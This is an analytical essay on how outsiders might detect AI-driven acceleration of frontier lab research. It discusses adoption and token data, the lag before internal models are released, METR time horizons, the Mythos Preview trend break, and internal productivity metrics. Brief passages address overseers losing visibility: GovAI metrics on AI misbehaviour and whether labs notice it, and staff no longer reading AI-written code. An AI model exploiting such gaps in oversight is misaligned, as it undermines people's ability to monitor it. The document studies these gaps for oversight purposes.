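Payment records show how much firms spend on AI. In October, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee, while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200. Each firm counts once in the adoption rate, however much it spends. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The records also show what customers use AI for and how that changes within months. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Among OpenAI's business customers, the number of weekly users of its agent Codex grew 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering between February and June.

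Anthropic can see how much of a task people hand over, which is hard to measure with a questionnaire. Producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A count of messages would therefore fall as people delegated more.

New results can appear quickly. Kharazian published Ramp's figures for October on 11 November. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey is about as fast but far less detailed. Its AI supplement and the official R&D statistics take much longer.

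### Only what is on sale

Even the providers' detailed records begin when a customer buys or opens a product. JPMorganChase, which tracks small businesses' payments for AI, warns that its figures leave out free tools and "custom developments", or systems a firm builds for itself. An unreleased model that a lab uses in its own research is an extreme case of a custom development. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) similarly cautions that Microsoft's estimates cover selected websites and apps but not AI inside enterprise systems.

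A lab might still appear in Ramp's data. TechInformed reports that Ramp's measure of AI spending includes rented cloud chips, so a lab that paid for them through Ramp would count as an adopter. But it would be one business among more than 85,000, and the bill would not show what the chips were used for.

Neither Ramp's adoption rate nor Anthropic's index for November 2025 could show how good Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.5, was. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported that adoption had stayed at 45% that month. Kharazian linked the rapid growth earlier in the year to a jump in what the models could do and thought that the effect had faded. The index results that Anthropic (2026) published in January came from conversations sampled in November, "just prior to the release of Opus 4.5".

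Usage figures can change sharply after a product is released. Misra and colleagues found a jump in new users after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its assistant in January 2025, and they attribute it to the assistant's accessibility and low cost. Such a jump may therefore reflect price more than capability.

Many users may not need a better model. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information. A model that is much better at designing experiments might not attract many more such users, even after its release.

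### Why a token count is ambiguous

Token counts measure how much work a model does rather than how many people use it, but a better model can push the total up or down. The total depends on how many tasks people assign, how many tokens the model needs for each and how often it has to try again.

Suppose a lab's researchers give a coding agent 1,000 tasks a month. Their old model uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and solves half the tasks. They then try two new models that each solve 80%. One is concise, and the other reasons at length before it answers.

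| Model and workload | Tokens per attempt | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 million |
| Concise new model, same tasks | 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 100 million |
| Concise new model, twice the tasks | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 200 million |
| New model that reasons at length, same tasks | 400,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 400 million |
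| Old model, twice the tasks | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 million |

With the concise model, the lab can solve 60% more tasks with half as many tokens, or more than three times as many tasks with the same number of tokens. If its token count doubles to 400 million, an outsider can't tell whether the lab has a better model or is using the old one more.

Published token counts have the same weakness. Anthropic does not adjust its counts for which model produced the tokens, even though Opus, its most capable widely used series, handles 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic finds that conversations about better-paid work generally use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one twentieth as many tokens as those about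 statistical assistants' tasks. OpenAI calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value" because a short answer can be worth much more than a long one.

Spending data doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the price of a token keeps changing. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in late summer, down from $1.15 in March. At the lower price, the same budget buys 69% more tokens. Price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic caused part of the fall, and cheaper models also drove much of the growth in token use. Some businesses had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff.

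By October the measures were growing at very different rates. Ramp's adoption rate rose by one percentage point that month. Spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price per token fell by 21%, which implies that businesses bought about 30% more tokens. These figures all describe the same customers over roughly the same month, and none of them measures how much better the models became.

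User counts can be just as inconsistent. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in the year to November 2025 while visits to its website grew only 1.5-fold, perhaps because people had moved to the app.

### OpenAI's customers and its staff

OpenAI's enterprise data include a rare comparison between a lab and its customers, focused on plugins. A plugin gives an agent instructions for a particular kind of work and connects it to a company's data and tools. For instance, a sales plugin might let an agent look up a customer's history and draft a proposal from earlier ones.

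| Group | Active users who use plugins each week |
|---|---|
| Typical business customers | 9% |
| Customers in the top 10% by tokens per user | 21% |
| OpenAI's own staff | 95% |

The gap between heavy users and typical firms has little to do with capability, since OpenAI says both have access to the same models. Heavy users have connected the models to more of their work. OpenAI's staff are even further ahead of heavy users than heavy users are of typical firms, but a statistic based only on customers would not show this second gap.

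The comparison is still weak evidence about unreleased models. OpenAI's employees know the product unusually well, can build plugins for their own needs and work for a company that wants to show what its agents can do. These factors could produce a very high rate even if staff used the same models as customers. The 95% also covers employees in general, including those in finance and sales, and can rise by at most five percentage points.

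Providers choose which figures to publish, and can change or drop them. OpenAI presents the 95% as a sign of "the potential for deeper adoption" by its customers, a framing that also gives them a reason to buy more. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that Ramp shifted its attention from adoption to spending per employee because the company thought the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Months later, its own index was still below 60%. Anthropic used to analyse seven-day samples and now samples continuously. Both changes improve the data but make it harder to compare one year with the next. None of these publications regularly reports what a lab does with its unreleased models.

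### Would counting internal use be enough?

Adding OpenAI's own staff to the totals would barely change a count of people. If its business customers had 10 million active users, 10% of whom used plugins, adding 8,000 employees, 95% of whom used them, would raise the share of plugin users from 10% to 10.07%.

The lab would make up a much larger share of a token count. If each of those employees generated 1,000 times as many tokens as the average customer, they would account for 44% of the total. A large increase in internal use would then be easy to see, particularly if OpenAI published it separately.

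OpenAI would first have to decide what counts as use. A lab typically trains a reasoning model by having it write many attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones, and it generates more tokens whenever it tests a model. Its token total could therefore rise sharply in a month when AI gave its researchers no extra help. The lab would need to count training and testing separately from the work the model did for staff.

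A monthly count of the tokens that each unreleased model generated on research tasks would be far more informative than anything in the customer data. Outsiders would learn that a new model existed, when researchers began to rely on it and how quickly they gave it more to do. They still would not know whether the research was going faster, because researchers might throw away most of the output or spend a lot of time correcting it. To measure that, the lab would also have to record which tasks the model finished, how long they would have taken a person, and how much of the work the researchers kept.

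## How far ahead of released models are the ones labs use themselves?

Labs rarely publish the date when their staff began using a model, but the few dates available suggest that staff start anywhere from six weeks to more than half a year before release. If the gap were only a day, missing data on internal use would matter little, because anyone could test nearly the same systems.

### Dates of first use and release

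The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided not to sell it openly, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity.

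OpenAI has twice published results from a model long before customers could use it. On 20 December 2024 it announced benchmark scores for o3, a reasoning model, and invited safety researchers to apply for access. It released o3 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, but the released version differed from the one tested in December. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It said it did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

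For older models, the best clue is often the date outside testers became involved. miclchen collected these dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Earliest known use or testing | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside testers | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
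| o3 | 20 December 2024 or before | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 or before | Not planned for several months | At least several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic decided against it in April 2026 | 42 days to partners, longer for everyone else |

Only the last row starts from a stated date of first internal use. In the other rows, OpenAI's own staff probably had the model before the starting date, so the true gaps are probably longer. The models may also be unrepresentative, because outsiders tested many others before release for undisclosed periods, as miclchen notes. More general accounts give the same order of magnitude. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes "weeks or months" of internal use, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports months for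 the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### What a lag hides

The faster models improve, the more capability a lag hides. METR tracks improvement mainly through the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR hires professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the time a person needs, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

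*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours by November 2026, with the later figure measured on a newer, harder set of tasks.

If models inside a lab improve at the same pace as released ones, the lab's horizon is longer than the public one by a factor of

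2^(lag / doubling time)

| Lag | Doublings missed | Factor | Internal horizon if the public one is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.4 | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 | 153 hours |

The same lag leaves a larger gap between internal and released models when progress is faster. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a three-month lag meant that internal models had a horizon about 1.4 times as long as that of released models.

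These factors are averages, because models improve in steps. Suppose a lab releases a model every two and a half months, roughly the interval between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and its staff get each one six weeks early. Staff and customers have the same model for the first month after a release, then staff have one with a horizon about 1.6 times as long for the next six weeks. The geometric mean of the ratio over the cycle is 1.3, as in the table.

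Testing adds more delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, publishes results only once the model is public, and skips some releases. It added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic's staff first used it. At the current pace, the time horizons on that chart grow by a factor of 1.6 in 73 days.

The factors are more reliable than the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the nine-month factor between about 4.8 and 6.9. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Estimates for individual models are even less certain. Cotra gives a horizon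 of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to detect a three-month lead, so even if a lab handed over its newest model for testing, the results might not show how far ahead it was.

A long horizon on tests also doesn't imply an equally long one in research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside two labs. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. An unreleased model with a test horizon of 48 hours therefore probably can't do two days of a researcher's ordinary work unaided. A factor of 1.8 also doesn't always represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from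 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Would competition keep the gap small?

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic but argue that long lags are too expensive for labs. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says labs recover much of a model's high training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay costs them money. If that pressure is strong enough, tests of released models follow internal progress by a few weeks, and nobody needs special access to see an acceleration.

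For ordinary commercial models, this is a good argument. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, which leaves little room for a long period of internal use. Some evidence also suggests that the lead can be small. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that two unreleased Anthropic models in METR's November data have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

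Competition no longer keeps the gap between internal use and public release short when a lab doesn't want to sell its best model or isn't allowed to. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview for safety reasons while its own researchers used it every day. Outsiders still learned about the model, because Anthropic published a long account of it and METR tested it, but they depended on Anthropic for the information. Government limits on which companies a lab may serve, which Ball complained about, would lengthen the gap even if the lab were eager to sell. So would a pause on releases that still allowed internal use. If the pause applied to every lab, it would also remove the fear of a rival releasing first.

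A growing lag between internal use and release is especially misleading. Suppose that in January a lab releases models three months after first using them internally, and that by the following January it waits nine months. The model released in the first January dates from the previous October, and the one released a year later dates from April, so outsiders see only six months of internal progress in twelve months. If the internal horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the public one will appear to double every 7.2. If the lab's progress had become twice as fast, with the internal horizon doubling every 1.8 months, the growing lag would hide the acceleration, and the public trend would stay at 3.6 months.

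A lab could also keep a model for research and never sell it. That would make sense if the model were too expensive to serve to millions of people but worth the cost for a few thousand researchers. The lab could still compete by training smaller models on the large model's outputs (distillation) and selling those. dprkay suspects that recent Opus models have been catching up with the Mythos line in this way. Customers would see the small models steadily improve, but they might never learn that the large one existed unless the lab was required to report it.

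A lab that runs thousands of agents on one problem can do things with a model that a subscriber can't, even if the model was released promptly. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users, though the multiplier is a guess.

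### Reading the public traces

Outsiders who can't see the internal models could look for their effects. The easiest to observe is the time between releases. Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by two months, a shorter gap than the previous one. Shorter gaps might mean faster research, but a lab can also release more often by making each improvement smaller or by using each model internally for less time before releasing it.

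Prices give some information about how labs made a model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd infers that Mythos Preview may be about five times larger than its predecessor because its price is about five times higher. Todd also tracks the cost of renting AI chips. It used to fall by about 30% a year, but by the time the article appeared it had risen by 30% in four months. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should bid up the price of the chips that run them. But the rise could also come from customers who have discovered coding agents, and we can't tell from the rental price who is bidding.

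The growth of combined revenue can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. In a simplified example, one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

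Hiring more researchers can also speed up progress, so its effect has to be subtracted before crediting AI. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Outsiders might get a rough headcount from job advertisements and staff profiles, but headcount can mislead because a few exceptional researchers can matter more than a hundred ordinary ones.

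Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of capability gains. Epoch AI tested whether progress has accelerated by comparing several trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break, and an exponential curve. A good fit can show that the rate of progress has changed, but it can't identify the cause.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported such a change, and people have argued about its cause ever since. The company tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method from the design of exams, to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. In outline, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

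*σ*(*a* × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model can therefore get an overall score without taking every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 with the break between the lines at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends on two models announced 61 days apart. An error of two points in one of their scores would change the later slope by 12 points a year, compared with an earlier slope of about 16 points a year. Errors of that size are plausible because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos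 Preview well.

Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up, but that AI had not doubled its pace. In interviews, the people responsible for the gains Anthropic could identify credited human research, without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have caused a jump that came from building it, so earlier models would have had to do so. When staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery on its own, inspection showed that its contribution was real but smaller.

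The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic kept the details of the research secret, though they can dispute the company's calculation of how much AI helps. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those estimates imply that a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times faster. Todd is more sceptical of the survey and cites an estimate that the true uplift is about 1.6, but thinks even that would make progress 1.2 times faster. Applying Todd's conversion to a fourfold uplift gives about 1.7. So the dispute is partly about how much each hour of research matters when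 experiments also need scarce computing power, which no benchmark can settle. Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the survey was almost the only direct public evidence and that outsiders couldn't tell exactly what the fourfold figure meant.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, it could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the public index. Second, Anthropic could have spent unusually heavily on training, as the model's high price suggests. Third, the model could have learned general skills that make long tasks easier. Fourth, AI could have made the researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible. On the public index, outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's existing trend, although it was far above Anthropic's own trend.

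Anthropic announced its next model, Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old trend, compared with nearly six points for Mythos Preview. This drop would be consistent with a one-off jump, but also with AI beginning to speed up research, because staff had been using Mythos Preview for less than two months, too short a time for it to have shaped much of the new model.

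By November more models were available, and METR had seen some that the public had not. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, though one could still argue for that from the public models alone. dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. The two readings differ on when the acceleration began, and therefore on which models could have caused it.

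A faster pace could have come from a new training method. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments that began that year, argued in November 2026 that Anthropic may have repeated what OpenAI did in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled that year, when it introduced reasoning models and the training method behind them. Nobody credited AI assistance with that acceleration, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in the public index. Each lab sped up once, so the same method, which Anthropic adopted later on a large scale, could explain both. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, but attributes more of it to AI labour.

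A trend break can't show which of these accounts is right, because they predict the same scores. If the slope doubles, the researchers may have had better AI, more chips for experiments, or one idea that improved every later training run. Several of these usually happen at once, and one can lead to another, since a better model earns money that buys more chips. Timing could help, because a speedup caused by AI should appear only after a lab has used a good model internally for long enough that researchers have changed how they work and the next training run has finished. But outsiders rarely know when internal use began. METR, which had access to internal data, tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

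Anthropic treats the trend mainly as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that if progress has not sped up, AI has not sped it up. This works as long as the other causes of progress hold steady. If new ideas were becoming harder to find, or a lab's supply of chips were growing more slowly, AI could be doing an increasing share of the research while the trend line stayed straight. Detecting this would require records of how the research was done as well as how good the models were.

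## What do labs' own records of AI use in research show?

Labs can't directly measure how much AI speeds up their research, because that would mean running the lab a second time with the same staff, chips and ideas but no AI, and comparing how long it took to build an equally good model. They can instead record things such as how many hours AI agents run, how much code staff produce and how many experiments they finish. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures like these in 2026. The figures show that AI does a great deal of the work at both companies, but using them to estimate how much faster progress has become requires further assumptions, and experts disagree about those.

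### What a lab could record

Chan and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 metrics. Toner and colleagues list seven signs of automation inside companies. Most of these fit into four groups.

| Group | Chan and colleagues | Toner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; computing power by activity; computing as a share of R&D spending | How the lab divides its R&D spending; whom it hires and lays off |
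| Activity | How researchers spend their time; AI's part in major decisions; what AI may do without approval | Size and difficulty of the tasks staff give to AI; new kinds of task for people |
| Research output | Comparisons of people working with and without AI; defects in AI's work; staff estimates of productivity | Researchers' impressions |
| Pace of progress | Fall in the computing needed to reach a given test score | Improvement in training methods; gap between internal and released models |

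One of Chan and colleagues' other four metrics is AI's score on tests of research tasks, which shows what AI could do rather than what it does at the lab. The remaining three measure how AI systems misbehave and whether the lab would notice.

A lab's accountants already record most of the inputs to its research. Chan and colleagues expect computing's share of R&D spending to rise as AI takes over work from people, but the share can also rise without further automation. If a lab that spends $3 billion on staff and $7 billion on computing then spends another $5 billion on a large training run, computing's share rises from 70% to 80%. Staff numbers are no clearer, because automation could lead a lab to hire either more people or fewer. Toner and colleagues add that very rapid automation could sideline researchers before the lab changed its hiring.

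Records of activity are closer to the work itself. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If researchers moved from writing code to instructing agents and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking that researchers do away from their computers. A list of what agents may do without approval shows the official policy, but staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. None of these records measures the quality of the work.

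To assess research output, a lab could randomly sample AI-written code and analyses, count the defects and record how long people took to find them. This works better for code than for science, where experts may disagree about what counts as a defect. A lab could also compare how people with AI, people without it and AI alone perform on similar tasks. Staff estimates of their own productivity are much easier to collect, but METR thought the published results of one Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

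Outsiders most want to know the pace of progress. If a lab needs half as much computing as last year to reach the same score, its methods have become twice as efficient. That figure doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements, and it arrives late. METR (2026) noted in July that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only once a model has those capabilities.

A lab can count activity almost immediately but learns about progress only later. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published mostly measure activity.

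### OpenAI's agents and their hours

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI concluded from its measurements that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents, which other agents start to handle parts of a task. An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. If one agent needs eight hours for a job that a better agent finishes in one,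 the worse agent adds eight times as much to the total.

The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so these sums measure staff usage, not OpenAI's costs, and a price cut would lower them even if nobody changed how they worked. If running time is as uneven as this usage, most researchers are well below the average of 3.1, and a minority who run many agents at once pull it up.

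The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agent, Codex, also increased, but that its computing power had grown significantly too. If a researcher ran 10 experiments a month last year and runs 20 this year, but the lab also has twice as many chips per researcher, the chips alone could explain the increase. OpenAI doesn't say how much its computing power grew, so readers can't separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of Codex.

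OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Without this grouping, the success rate could fall while agents improved, because researchers give harder tasks to better agents. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. On METR's tests, the best models of the period completed longer tasks without help at least half the time. OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, which may leave out much of the more open-ended research.

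A fall in human interventions could mean that agents need less help or that people have stopped checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the intervention rate does not show whether staff understand the code or only react when something fails. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

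Some of OpenAI's best evidence is that people ask each other for help less often. Posts to a main internal technical support channel declined. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments noticed attendance falling, and one stopped holding them. These declines are harder to inflate than running time, because a researcher whose experiment still doesn't work has good reason to keep asking.

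OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. It expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures because, as agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and limit progress. It still thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating" the work.

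### A list of what AI researchers do

To find out what its agents were working on, OpenAI sorted their output tokens by research task, using a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy that economists often use to study automation. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, the first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any work in the field.

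Epoch AI divides AI research into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating. It breaks these into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong. It made the list to avoid measuring only what is easy to measure. When a benchmark score rises, the list shows which parts of a researcher's job the benchmark covers.

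In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent work at OpenAI. By August, use had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens the agents produced. That fits OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities, but token counts are a poor measure of influence on decisions. An agent can recommend cancelling a project in one sentence and then write 10,000 lines of code for its replacement.

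Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0, where it adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's results on this scale for August 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of R&D work (level 4), meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or higher, where AI at least does large chunks of a task under close direction.

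OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not comparable, although both labs use Epoch AI's work. OpenAI used the categories to sort tokens, and Anthropic used the scale to rate how much of the work AI does. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and two labs might rate the same work differently. The list could also become outdated, because it describes how people do research. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos to one another, or might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research.

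### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, reaching eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter. Elsewhere the article gives the baseline for this comparison as 2021–2025, which can't be quite right if output was already rising in 2025.

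By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, so the measured success rate depends partly on how accurately that model detects Claude's mistakes.

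Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first set shows that newer models are improving, but the 64% does not mean they have better judgement than researchers, because that set included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

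Anthropic says that eightfold growth in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, a reply to Anthropic's figures, the economist DeLong retells a possibly apocryphal story about a joint project between IBM and Microsoft. IBM measured its contribution by the lines of code its teams had written, and Microsoft replied that it was prouder of the code it had refactored, or restructured without changing what the code did.

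### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much researcher uplift the eightfold increase would imply. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The simplest version of the model divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. Kwa assumes that coding took half of the time, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The uplift is much less than 8 because extra code becomes less useful when researchers have no more time to decide what to do with it.

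The uplift estimate depends heavily on how much of researchers' time coding is assumed to take. The uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took a third of their time and 4 if it took two thirds. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer when Kwa asked people what seemed reasonable, and acknowledges that a thorough analysis should vary this assumption.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. This elasticity measures how readily researchers substitute one kind of work for another when the first becomes easier to do. At 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. At high values, more code can make up for less of everything else. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but Kwa found that the choice of value hardly affects the answer.

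| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times as much code | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

With a low elasticity, researchers spend the time they save on other work, so coding must have become far faster to explain the growth in code. With a high elasticity, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out. This is partly a coincidence, because they cancel best when the amount of code has grown about 7.4 times. If it had grown thirtyfold, the elasticity would matter much more. One of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose is how researchers divide their time. A current record of this at Anthropic would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

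The result appears to contradict Amdahl's law, which limits the gain to a factor of 2 if AI speeds up only half of the work. The law assumes fixed proportions (an elasticity of 0), so researchers could use at most twice as much code as before, however fast they could write it. Kwa concludes from the eightfold increase that the proportions can't be fixed. A sceptic could conclude instead that they are fixed and that at least three quarters of the new code is surplus. Kwa's inference relies on researchers spending their time where it does the most good, which Kwa concedes is "somewhat dubious", since people may also write code with AI for fun.

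### How much of the code is useful?

The model counts a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift is smaller. Kwa considers a case where coding time was evenly split between the two, and AI made researchers 22.6 times faster at unimportant code but only 2.8 times faster at important code. Total code still rises eightfold, but the uplift falls to about 2.5.

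AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code per task (95% confidence interval) when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the company's code, output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and it more than tripled over the next six months.

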